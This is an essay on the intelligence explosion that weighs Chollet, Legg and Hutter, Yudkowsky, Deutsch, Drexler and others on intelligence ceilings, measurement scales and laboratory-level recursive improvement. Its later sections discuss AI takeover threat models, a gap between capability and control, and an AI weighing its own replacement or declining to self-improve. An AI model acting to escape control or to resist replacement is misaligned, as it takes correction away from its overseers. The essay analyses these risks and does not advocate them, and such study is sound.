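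A guessing game shows where such a bound could come from. One player picks one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and a learner tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A learner who checks the rules one at a time needs about 512 questions on average. The best strategy eliminates half of the remaining rules with each question, so it needs ten, and no learner can do better on average, whatever its hardware. A learner that needs twelve questions is at 83% of the best possible efficiency, and further improvements can save it at most two questions.

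The bound in the game is mathematically certain, but it holds only for a given starting point. If the learner has noticed over many games that the other player always picks from the same 16 rules, it needs only four questions. That knowledge goes in the denominator of Chollet's ratio, so it doesn't count as greater intelligence. He also treats speed, memory and recall as separate from intelligence, because people can get most of these from calculators, notebooks and databases. So a machine could learn everything in the world's libraries, think a million times faster than any person and run as ten thousand copies, with almost no increase in its intelligence in Chollet's sense. Concluding from his bound that such a machine is impossible confuses his sense of "intelligence" with a broader one.

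Towell reads Chollet as claiming that people are already close to the bound. The evidence was that people solved about 85% of the puzzles in ARC, a test Chollet designed to measure how well a system works out a new rule from a few examples, while AI systems did much worse despite having far more data. That gap has closed on the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), gives that model a verified score of 97.5%. This doesn't show that the model is nearer the bound than people are, because the score doesn't account for how much data was used to train it. In another remark on Willison's weblog, Chollet said that passing the first version of ARC shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but tells us little about how much. Nobody seems to have measured how close people are to the bound.

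### A score over all environments

The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence has a maximum too, although it comes from people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what the definitions of psychologists and AI researchers have in common, and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

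Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon and stands for the agent's intelligence. The other terms mean the following:

- π is the agent's policy, a complete rule that says what it does after every possible history of observations.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It can be a game, a maze or a market, as long as a program could describe how it behaves.
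- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total, however long the agent stays.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and each further bit halves the weight.

The weights favour simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The way Legg and Hutter encode programs also guarantees that the weights sum to at most 1. Since V can't exceed 1 either, no agent can have a total above 1.

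A toy version with only three environments shows how the cap works.

| Environment | Weight | Agent's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Total | 0.875 | | 0.55 |

An agent with a perfect score in every environment would reach 0.875, the sum of the weights. This agent scores 0.55, so it can improve by at most 59%. It cannot double its intelligence, because that would require a score of 1.10.

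Even 0.875 may be out of reach, because environments can reward conflicting actions. For example, A might reward only agents that begin by moving left, and B only agents that begin by moving right. An agent that can't tell beforehand which one it is in can't do well in both. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, makes the best possible trade-off across all such conflicts. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, because no program can calculate K.

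Under Legg and Hutter's definition, no agent can score above 1, and no agent can score higher than AIXI. The first limit is partly a matter of convention. Rewards over an endless future could add up to infinity, and the usual remedy is to discount later rewards at some rate. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on a rate that somebody has to choose, so they capped the total instead. The second limit is more substantial, because AIXI would still rank highest if every score were multiplied by a million or the scale were stretched in some other way.

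The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of two agents can depend on the programming language used to measure K. Different weights could rank a different agent first, but they wouldn't remove the cap as long as the weights have a finite sum and no environment gives more than a fixed amount of reward.

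An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework always tries to get as much reward as it can, and they write that "in a sense its goal is fixed". The goal is flexible in a broader sense, because the environment determines what earns a reward, such as winning at chess or finding the way out of a maze. AIXI does not evaluate whether reward is worth having, yet it has the highest possible score. Υ therefore measures instrumental intelligence, and by that measure it makes sense to say that one fixed-goal optimiser is more intelligent than another. A critic who thinks that intelligence includes questioning one's goals will reject the definition, but has to explain why.

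Legg and Hutter also leave computational efficiency out of their definition, because they consider it superfluous or wrong to include. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Their definition does favor efficiency with data, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime, and this makes it closer to Chollet's definition than it looks.

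A capped score can also hide enormous differences in ability. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its Υ is very low because it can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, then chess has a weight of less than 10^(−300), and improving from a beginner to a perfect player would barely change the total.

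### Speed and intelligence

People often confuse an explosion in computing speed, which is easier to picture, with an explosion in intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) separates the two through a series of thought experiments about minds in a virtual world whose computing power keeps growing.

If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, nothing changes for the inhabitants, who couldn't detect the speed-up unless they could observe the world outside. If the extra power only adds more inhabitants, each of them is as intelligent as before, though a larger society might produce more inventions. If only the surroundings speed up, a mind gets more information for each action but has less time to think about it. A mind gains more thinking time for each decision only if it speeds up and its surroundings don't. That should lead to better decisions, up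 to the limit of what anyone could work out from the available information.

Walsh makes a similar point with his "fast thinking dog", which is still unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. Hutter adds that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Extra thinking time doesn't help a dog play chess, but a chess engine can use it to look further ahead, so a faster engine plays better. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence differ but are hard to separate clearly.

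How much a machine gains from speed also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and a machine that runs a thousand times faster plays no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no practical computer could search every line to the end of the game, so players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks that the real world is vastly richer than chess and may have no upper limit, but he doesn't claim to have shown this.

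Besides getting faster, a self-improving machine could look for better methods, as the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Hutter's argument rules out only the inference that minds will keep getting more intelligent because computers will keep getting faster.

### Points and doublings

Whether intelligence "explodes" can depend on the scale used to measure it. If one measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, even though the machines are the same. Walsh calls this a mathematical quibble, but it has serious consequences. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the lack of a clear way to measure intelligence among the objections to the singularity.

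Hutter shows how extreme the effect can be. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, the score of a perfect player. Rescaling I to 1/(1 − I) keeps every player in the same order, but it turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100, and the perfect player's 1 into infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because the step from 0.99 to 1 doesn't look like an infinite gain in intelligence, and he doubts that the mathematical explosion corresponds to a real one.

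Two measures of recent AI progress differ in much the same way. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, cover two of the same models:

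| Model | Release | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |

The index rose by 24 points while the horizon grew 61-fold, or almost six doublings. METR later corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, but a cut of that size would still leave a 49-fold increase. A graph of the index would show a modest rise, while a graph of the horizon would show explosive growth.

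The trends since then follow the same pattern. An Epoch AI data insight (September 2026) reports that the best scores in its index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The January table implies that METR's horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon that requires 80% success. A steady yearly gain in points is compatible with a steady doubling time, because exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

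Percentages can't settle the matter, because they depend on where the scale's zero is set, and that is a convention. GPT-5's index score is 19% higher than GPT-4's, but if Epoch added 100 points to every score, the increase would fall to 11% without any change in the models. IQ has the same problem. Its designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, at 15. Chollet is right about "10,000 IQ", because that score would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and no group of people could ever give it a meaning.

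"Doubling" is meaningful for quantities with a natural zero and a unit, such as speed in operations per second, the cost of a task in dollars, or task length in minutes. A machine that does a job for $5 instead of $10 has halved the cost. But none of these quantities is intelligence. A task that takes a person two hours may be harder than a one-hour task, or it may be the one-hour task done twice.

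Measures with good units can also lack tasks long enough to test the strongest models. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could give only a lower bound of 16 hours. It would be unwise to extend the curve of doublings past that point as though reliable measurements supported it.

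The choice of scale matters even for Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity, because his condition compares ratios. Scores of 100, 110 and 121 satisfy it, but their logarithms don't. Anyone who uses his argument therefore needs a capacity with a real unit.

Changing the scale used to measure intelligence, in any way, doesn't change which system is ahead or when a system first did something. So it's clearer to state the prediction of an intelligence explosion in dates. Someone might predict that less than two years after a machine first matches the best human researchers, a machine will do a year of a laboratory's research in a day. That prediction could turn out true or false without anyone having to agree on a unit of intelligence first.

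### No free lunch

Chollet's best-known attack on the intelligence explosion, an essay from 2017, is mostly about the environment and civilisation that a mind depends on. In it, he also argues mathematically that general intelligence does not exist. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. If so, a method can be good only at particular kinds of problem, and it makes no sense to say that a machine's general intelligence is rising.

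The theorem is easy to check in a small case. A coin is tossed three times, and a predictor sees the first two results and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. Each pair of opening tosses is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another, so any rule the predictor follows, such as repeating the second result or guessing its opposite, is right in exactly four of the eight.

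Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped found. He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because it treats every possible sequence as equally likely. Someone who believed that would see a coin land heads a thousand times in a row and still give even odds on the next toss. The actual universe has regularities that a learner can find.

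His main example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any tosses this is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6. If a biased coin lands heads 73 times in 100 tosses, the rule gives 74/102, or about 0.725, with no prior information about the bias. It works just as well for a bias of 7%. If the coin is fair, the rule soon settles near 1/2 and loses very little.

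Yudkowsky uses this to rank methods by their generality. A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well with that coin and also copes with all the others. But when heads and tails alternate, it keeps giving heads a chance of about 1/2, while a person sees the pattern. Solomonoff induction ranks highest. It is a theoretical method that considers every pattern a program could generate and favours the simpler programs. Each method does well in a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before. None of them beats chance across all conceivable worlds, but a method only has to work in the world where it is used.

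Legg and Hutter also say the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because the theorem assumes equal weights for all environments and their measure gives more weight to simple ones.

This seems enough to defeat the argument that general intelligence is impossible, but it doesn't show that intelligence can rise forever. If anything, it suggests a limit, because Yudkowsky's ranking has a top, which is a method no ordinary computer can run. Both sides can agree that there is a limit and still disagree about whether people are near it.

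Towell uses the theorem to argue against Chollet's later position. If no method is best for every kind of problem, then anyone who calls human intelligence nearly optimal has to say for which problems. Towell suggests that it is nearly optimal for the problems evolution tested, such as keeping track of a small social group or planning a few steps with a tool, and falls short on others. This objection is reasonable, and it shows a tension in Chollet's views. The theorem rules out a single best learner unless one favours some problems over others, but calling a learner nearly optimal assumes that a best one is possible.

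### Universal minds and better equipment

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason for doubting that intelligence can keep rising. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people have already crossed the only threshold that matters. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Any universal computer can carry out every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
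2. People create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and this method can reach anything that has an explanation.
3. So a machine could not understand anything that people are in principle unable to understand.
4. A machine might think faster and remember more, but people can add speed and memory to their own thinking with technology.

On this view, asking how far a machine could surpass human understanding is like asking how much more universal one computer can be than another.

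The argument depends mostly on step 2, which step 1 doesn't establish. A patient clerk with enough paper could work through every calculation inside a language model without learning what any of it was for. Being able to carry out a computation is different from understanding the result. Deutsch's claim about explanations may be true, but it is a further claim about human minds, and the theory of computation doesn't prove it.

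Even if all four steps hold, the condition "given enough time" matters a great deal. A machine running at a million times human speed would do a century of human thinking in about 53 minutes. A person could in principle follow the same reasoning, but wouldn't live long enough to finish it.

Towell doubts that tools can make up for the limits of human memory. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but the reader still has to relate them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of many parts at once. People had not solved that problem after decades of work with supercomputers. The example shows a large practical gap between people and AlphaFold, but Towell goes too far in saying that such problems can't be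 broken into small pieces. The computer that runs AlphaFold works entirely through an enormous number of tiny calculations. People lack the capacity to perform them all and make sense of the whole.

Another argument for a ceiling is that "superintelligence" is a misleading name for ordinary intelligence with better equipment. Every thinking system has to cope with missing information, scarce resources and conflicting demands, and according to this argument there are only a few basic ways to do so. Once a system can use all of them well, more speed and memory let it apply them faster and more widely, but don't give it a new one. Similarly, a crane can lift far more than a person, but it does the same kind of work. On this view, it is a category error to call the extra power a higher kind of intelligence.

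The weak point is the step from a complete list of operations to a limit on what a system can do with them. Engineers can build any digital computer out of a single kind of logic gate, called NAND, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A pocket calculator and the machine that runs AlphaFold could use the same operation, and we couldn't tell from that which of them can predict the shape of a protein. It's also hard to show that the list of ways of coping is complete, since failing to imagine another one doesn't prove that none exists. Even if there is such a ceiling, a machine could still improve itself rapidly until it got there.

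### Small gaps near a ceiling

Yudkowsky argues that something can have a limit and still matter, and he calls the opposite assumption "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, he points out, but a fireproof suit won't help anyone standing near it. Hutter similarly concedes that in a society of agents close to the maximum of his own measure, a tiny advantage in score might decide which of them survives or holds power, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

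Long tasks show how this can happen. Suppose a task consists of many steps, each step has the same chance of going right, and a single mistake ruins the whole. The accuracy of a step can never exceed 100%. The number of steps that a system can complete with a 50% chance of success, however, has no such limit:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
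| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

Raising the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets the system take on tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks as small as the last polish on Chollet's ball. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps the system can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69/(1 − p). Apart from the constant, this is the formula Hutter used to turn a bounded score into an unbounded one. He thought the rescaled numbers probably had no real counterpart, but here they measure the length of task a machine can finish, which matters a good deal to its users.

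Real tasks differ from this example because some steps are harder than others, and a system that detects its own mistakes can recover from them. Still, the example may help explain how METR's horizons could grow 61-fold during a period when many test scores were already too high to double.

When someone argues that intelligence can't rise far above the human level, Yudkowsky often asks why the same argument wouldn't also rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our genetic material, but only people have travelled to the Moon. Chimpanzees' minds also have limits and depend on their surroundings, so neither fact is enough to show that intelligence can't rise far above ours.

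Deutsch has an answer to this that Chollet lacks. If people can in principle understand anything and chimpanzees can't, then the gap between the two species comes from a threshold that people have crossed, and there is no second one. Anyone using the comparison against Deutsch would first have to show that people are not universal in his sense.

Go is a better test, because nobody disputes that people understand it. Skill at Go has a ceiling, since the game has a perfect strategy, and people had studied it for more than two thousand years. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only from the rules and games against itself, and it passed the best human players in three days. However universal human minds may be, the best human play was still well below the ceiling. Scientific research doesn't have exact rules or an immediate way to tell who has won, as Go does, so the room for improvement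 beyond human ability may be smaller in research, or harder to reach.

The intelligence explosion that Good originally predicted could begin even if intelligence has a limit, as long as that limit is well above the human level. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, notes that Good was more concerned with how an explosion would begin than with how far it would go. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top of his scale, but he says he can't rule it out.

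## Is it one machine that improves, or the system that builds it?

Good pictured a machine that designs a better machine. Real AI systems come from laboratories, which depend on chip factories, power stations, universities and several centuries of mathematics. Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this whole system designs AI, rather than any single mind. "Our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", he writes in a passage that MIRI's reply quotes. If he is right, people who expect one machine to redesign itself into a superintelligence have mistaken a part for the whole.

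### Chollet's situational argument

The essay moves from single minds to civilisation in roughly four steps:

1. What a mind can do depends on its body, upbringing, tools and culture. Chollet says that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and he asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.
2. Better brains alone therefore don't bring much more power. If they did, people with extremely high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems, and in practice they don't.
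3. No person can build an AI more intelligent than themselves. Civilisation might, over a long time, with books, computers and countless contributors. The resulting AI would be no more able than a person to build its own superior.
4. Civilisation already improves itself recursively, because better tools help people make better tools. Future AIs will join that loop without changing its character.

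Yudkowsky accepts that minds depend on their surroundings, and says he knows of no major technical writer who thinks otherwise. But a mind that needs experience may not need much. If an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, Chollet's premise would be true, but the AI would hardly have slowed down. The case of the wild children is also weak evidence about what an engineer could build. Human children have always grown up around other people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could manage without them.

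Language models have since made the point more concrete, because their training draws on a large part of civilisation's written record. Chollet could fairly say that this shows how much they owe to civilisation. But a model could owe everything it knows to that record and still do new work without further human help, and the forecast is about what an AI could do after training.

Yudkowsky also argues that we can't predict what a much larger or faster brain would achieve by looking at people with high IQs. Human brains share one design and differ only slightly in size. Even Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster.

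The remaining claim is that an AI working alone couldn't build one superior to itself, and this is where the confusion of part and whole is supposed to lie.

### A loop that already runs

Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, agrees with Chollet that machines have long helped to improve machines. People design new tools with the latest tools, including programs that do calculations no human could. Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers design chips on computers that use Intel's own faster chips. Those computers run better simulations and take over more of the work on the next chip. Intel has improved itself this way for decades, yet its growth slowed as it got larger.

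In this example, Intel improves its chips and its own ability to design them. The company therefore improves itself, although the chips it uses for every improvement do not improve themselves. Vinding adds that even Intel is a small part of the world economy and depends completely on the rest of it. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

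In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued for a whole-economy view. He thought that most useful innovations are small, come from many places and spread through trade and copying. He therefore thought that no single project was likely to pull far ahead of everyone else, and that if machine intelligence made growth faster, it would do so across the economy. On his reading of history, growth had already jumped to a much faster rate with farming and again with industry, and it could jump again.

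Chollet and Hanson thus agree that the whole system does the improving, but disagree about how fast it improves. Chollet calls the progress of civilisation roughly linear. Yudkowsky says that even Hanson, his opponent, would strongly object to the idea that all systems progress at that pace. Improvement by the whole system isn't necessarily gradual, so Chollet needs a separate argument that it will be.

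### Does the word "individual" matter?

Chollet says the usual story equates intelligence with the problem-solving of "individual intelligent agents". Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't see what the word "individual" adds. It makes little difference to him whether a computing system contains one agent or a hundred, as long as its outward behavior is coherent and goal-directed.

This answers the objection when the parts act coherently. Suppose ten thousand copies of a model share one set of instructions and run a research programme together. The group improves itself even though no single copy does, and that distinction would not help anyone competing with it. The forecast would still be right, even if a critic correctly insisted that only the group was improving.

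The reply covers much less when the whole includes people who disagree. A laboratory's engineers, managers, investors and regulators want different things, and civilisation includes rival laboratories and rival states. When such a system improves its AI, we can't infer that an agent with a goal is behind the improvement. So Yudkowsky seems right that "individual" hardly matters for predicting how fast capabilities will rise, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the improved system will do and whether anyone inside can stop it.

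Yudkowsky also doubts that large groups are as formidable as Chollet suggests. In Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky argues that people exchange ideas slowly, through speech and text, and that a thousand brains don't add up to one brain a thousand times as powerful. That is a good reason not to judge a group by its size alone, but a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, while scientists can work on a thousand problems at once. Nobody expects a single physicist to outperform all the others combined.

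### What AlphaGo Zero did without

Yudkowsky thinks Chollet's argument assumes a general rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilisation that has worked hard on it. His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human players in three days without the recorded games and stronger opponents that Go masters learn from. Even Deep Blue was a counterexample, though a weaker one. If the rule still holds for the problem of building an AI, he says, Chollet has to state that and give a reason to believe it.

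Vinding discusses AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned Go, chess and shogi in under 24 hours each, after decades of work on hardware and years of work by many people on the algorithm. The results were also less one-sided than the headlines implied. In 100 chess games against the existing program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

Both descriptions are accurate, because civilisation supplies both knowledge of Go and the means of building Go programs. AlphaGo Zero did without the knowledge but relied entirely on the means. It only played Go and didn't design a better Go program, so it worked at the object level throughout. Yudkowsky himself says that the rapid progress at Go involved nothing he would remotely call a seed AI.

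The example refutes the general rule, and with it any argument that civilisation must always stay ahead of a single system. But AI design might be an exception, because a Go program can generate all the experience it needs by playing, whereas an AI researcher has to run experiments on expensive hardware that other people make. It's an empirical question whether a sufficiently capable AI could get by with the hardware it already had, or arrange for more, and Chollet hasn't shown that it couldn't.

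### Loops with different speeds

Chollet counts robot manufacturing, military empires and personal investing as recursive self-improvement, since success in each provides the means of further success. Yudkowsky agrees that if the phrase covers every process with a positive feedback loop, the world is full of them. But a nuclear weapon contains such a loop too, as neutrons release more neutrons, and having that in common with investing doesn't make it safe. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of assuming that a familiar kind of process must be safe "precedented, therefore harmless".

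The difference is generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. If a process gains 10% per round and a round takes a year, it ends the year 1.1 times as capable as it began. If a round takes a week, the same 10% gain compounds over 52 rounds to make the process about 142 times as capable, and only this faster version resembles an explosion.

This makes the breadth of Chollet's definition a problem for him. Recursive self-improvement in his sense has existed for millennia without an intelligence explosion, but that isn't evidence about a much faster loop. Still, having a name for fast loops doesn't show that AI development will be one.

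Yudkowsky disputes Chollet's statement that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". He imagines speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold while giving them only computers and no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might become 50 times faster, since computing power would hold them back. Even a twofold or threefold speed-up would contradict Chollet. Vinding thinks that shortages of hardware and energy would soon become the limit, but that is different from Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant one.

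### Barak's middle position

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, though not with its title. Like Chollet, he thinks the few people who changed the course of history typically needed more than intelligence to do so. But he says scientific progress has been accelerating because science uses its own results. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers.

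Barak grants that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would make discoveries come faster, but he doesn't expect progress to happen that way. He expects people to keep using their tools to make better tools, and he thinks treating algorithms as a new species is no more useful than treating the weather as a god. He still sees a real chance that people will create a technology that eventually destroys them.

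His comment is brief, and he gives little evidence for the acceleration. It is interesting because he accepts an accelerating loop but still rejects the idea of a mind that rewrites itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed a similar position in detail.

### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, starts from what AI companies make. They mostly make services, systems that perform a task for a client, such as translating a text or recognising a face. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI can increasingly provide that too. His argument for recursive improvement is short:

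1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler, like Good, bases his loop on the fact that designing AI is one of the things people do, but he doesn't need any one machine to surpass people at everything. One system might search for better network designs, another might improve training methods, and a third might design chips. By 2017, programs had found better network designs and better rules for adjusting a network during training, although people still had to define the options the programs searched.

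None of these systems has to change itself. System A could improve the training code that produces system B, and B could then design a better replacement for A, with both products getting better each round. Drexler calls the regress of developers who develop developers "loopy, not infinite", and says that in his model "there is no locus of activity that corresponds to recursive 'self' improvement". In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference, he described the result as an AI technology base "being advanced at AI speed".

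He also separates learning from competence. A machine can be capable without learning from its own experience the way people do. A company that makes self-driving cars can collect data from its whole fleet, train a new version centrally and send it to every car, so that the learning happens in the training process and not in the cars as they drive.

Drexler expects services to come before self-transforming agents because any system able to redesign itself could also help design other systems, and its developers would first use that ability in ordinary research. Confining the whole process to one autonomous machine would make it harder to build and test, and he sees no compensating advantage. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his more recent writing, lists the idea that recursive improvement of AI looks much more inevitable than "recursive self-improvement".

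### Is the whole system an agent?

A proponent could answer, as Yudkowsky did to Chollet, that a collection of services might behave like one agent. Drexler replies that even if every part maximises a utility function, the whole may not have one. A laboratory that chooses between three candidate models by majority vote gives a simple example:

| Team | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
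|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Product | B | C | A |
| Finance | C | A | B |

Each team has consistent preferences, but different majorities of teams prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function for the laboratory would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. So the laboratory isn't a fixed-goal optimiser, however intelligent its members are.

Real organisations usually have someone who breaks ties, and many behave consistently enough for outsiders to predict them. Drexler also accepts that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that dangerous agents could emerge from such combinations without anyone intending it. His argument shows only that a system of capable parts needn't be an agent. We have to examine a particular system to find out how closely it resembles one.

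In 2023, Drexler revisited his report in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* and found that language models had confirmed some of it and weakened the rest. Companies did use AI to develop AI, chiefly by having models write training data and give feedback on other models' answers. But he had expected many specialised systems, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, converse and write code. This "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim that general agents would be harder to build than services. He now thought people would probably build such agents, though he still saw no good reason to.

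### The loop in a laboratory in 2026

AI development in 2026 resembles Drexler's picture more than that of a solitary seed AI. In simplified form, one round goes like this:

1. People in a laboratory decide what the next model should be able to do and how much computing power to spend on it.
2. Current models write much of the code, run experiments, and produce or grade training data.
3. A training run turns the code, data and computing power into a new model.
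4. Human and automated evaluators test it, and people decide whether to release it or change it.
5. The new model takes over its predecessor's share of the work.

The old model is no more intelligent at the end of this round, and it stays the same until the laboratory retires it. The laboratory has improved, because it now has a better model to work with. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this distinction in October 2025, when he wrote that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", but at the stage of AI that improves "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted by Deni Ellis Béchard in Scientific American).

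Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown a great deal since then, but the laboratory and the model are still distinct. Even if models did all of the research, each could still hand the work to a separate successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine works similarly on a smaller scale. Each edit produces a new agent and leaves the parent unchanged, so if we say the machine improves itself, "itself" refers to a line of descent.

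If each generation helps to build a better one sooner, capabilities can rise very fast whether or not we call the generations one machine. As far as speed is concerned, then, the question of identity is only a quibble, and we can say the system improves itself just as people say a company or a species does. Identity starts to matter when we also assume a goal.

### What happens to the goal

Omohundro's argument that a machine would try to improve itself assumes that its goal stays the same when it does. A chess engine that rewrites its search routine still has the goal of scoring chess points, but a newly trained successor might have a different goal.

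Suppose that the engine expects to score 650 points in its remaining 1,000 games. It could let a successor take its place, which would score 900 points if its goal were chess and none if its goal were something else. Judged by the engine's own goal, the replacement is worthwhile only if the successor has more than about a 72% chance of having the right goal, since 0.72 × 900 is about 650. By contrast, a laboratory that wants a better chess program can train several successors, test them and discard any that play a different game. If the laboratory loses interest in chess, it can give the next successor a new goal, and the technology will go on improving.

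In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) disputes the assumption, common in classic arguments for AI risk, that capable systems with goals will try to improve themselves. He raises a worry like the engine's, that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, and concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. If he is right, such an AI might decline to take part in the loop. That doesn't show that the loop would stop, because a laboratory needs only its current model's work to build a successor, whether or not the model wants one.

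Goals can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a blog post, argues that a self-improving process can drift away from its objective one iteration at a time. If each generation had an independent 95% chance of keeping the goal intact, the goal would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. Errors in a real laboratory wouldn't be independent, and evaluators would catch some of them, but the calculation shows why a goal may not last as long as the improvement does.

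There are therefore two claims to assess. The first is that AI technology will improve recursively, with each generation helping to produce a better one. The second is that an agent will improve itself while keeping its goal. The technology could improve through a hundred successors that each have a different goal, and an agent could keep its goal through a few rewrites and then run out of useful changes. Evidence about AI systems that help with AI research mostly supports the first claim, and it is a mistake to treat it as equally good evidence for the second.

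### Which dangers depend on which claim

The two claims matter differently to different arguments about risk. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate several routes to catastrophe and point out that a single "rogue AI" can't represent them all. Some routes need neither claim:

| Argument | Does technology have to improve recursively? | Does a self-improving agent have to keep its goal? |
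|---|---|---|
| One AI improves itself until nobody can stop it from pursuing its original goal | Yes | Yes |
| An automated laboratory produces a powerful agent with a harmful goal | Yes | No |
| AI improves so fast that safeguards fall behind | Yes, if AI research by AI causes the speed | No |
| People use powerful AI to do great harm | No | No |
| People hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back | No | No |

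Only the first of these arguments depends on a goal that lasts through the loop. An automated laboratory can produce a dangerous agent even if none of the earlier models had the harmful goal, because a training mistake in the final round would be enough to give the last model that goal.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem of safeguards as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control. They write it as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), but warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale. The gap widens whenever capability rises faster than control, whatever the systems' goals are and whether the improvement comes from one machine or an industry. A wider gap doesn't by itself mean disaster, because existing safeguards may have some margin.

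Locating the self-improvement loop in the laboratory rather than in a single machine therefore removes the grounds for one kind of alarm but leaves several others intact. It may even make some of them more pressing, since a laboratory can speed up its research without a machine that understands and rewrites itself.

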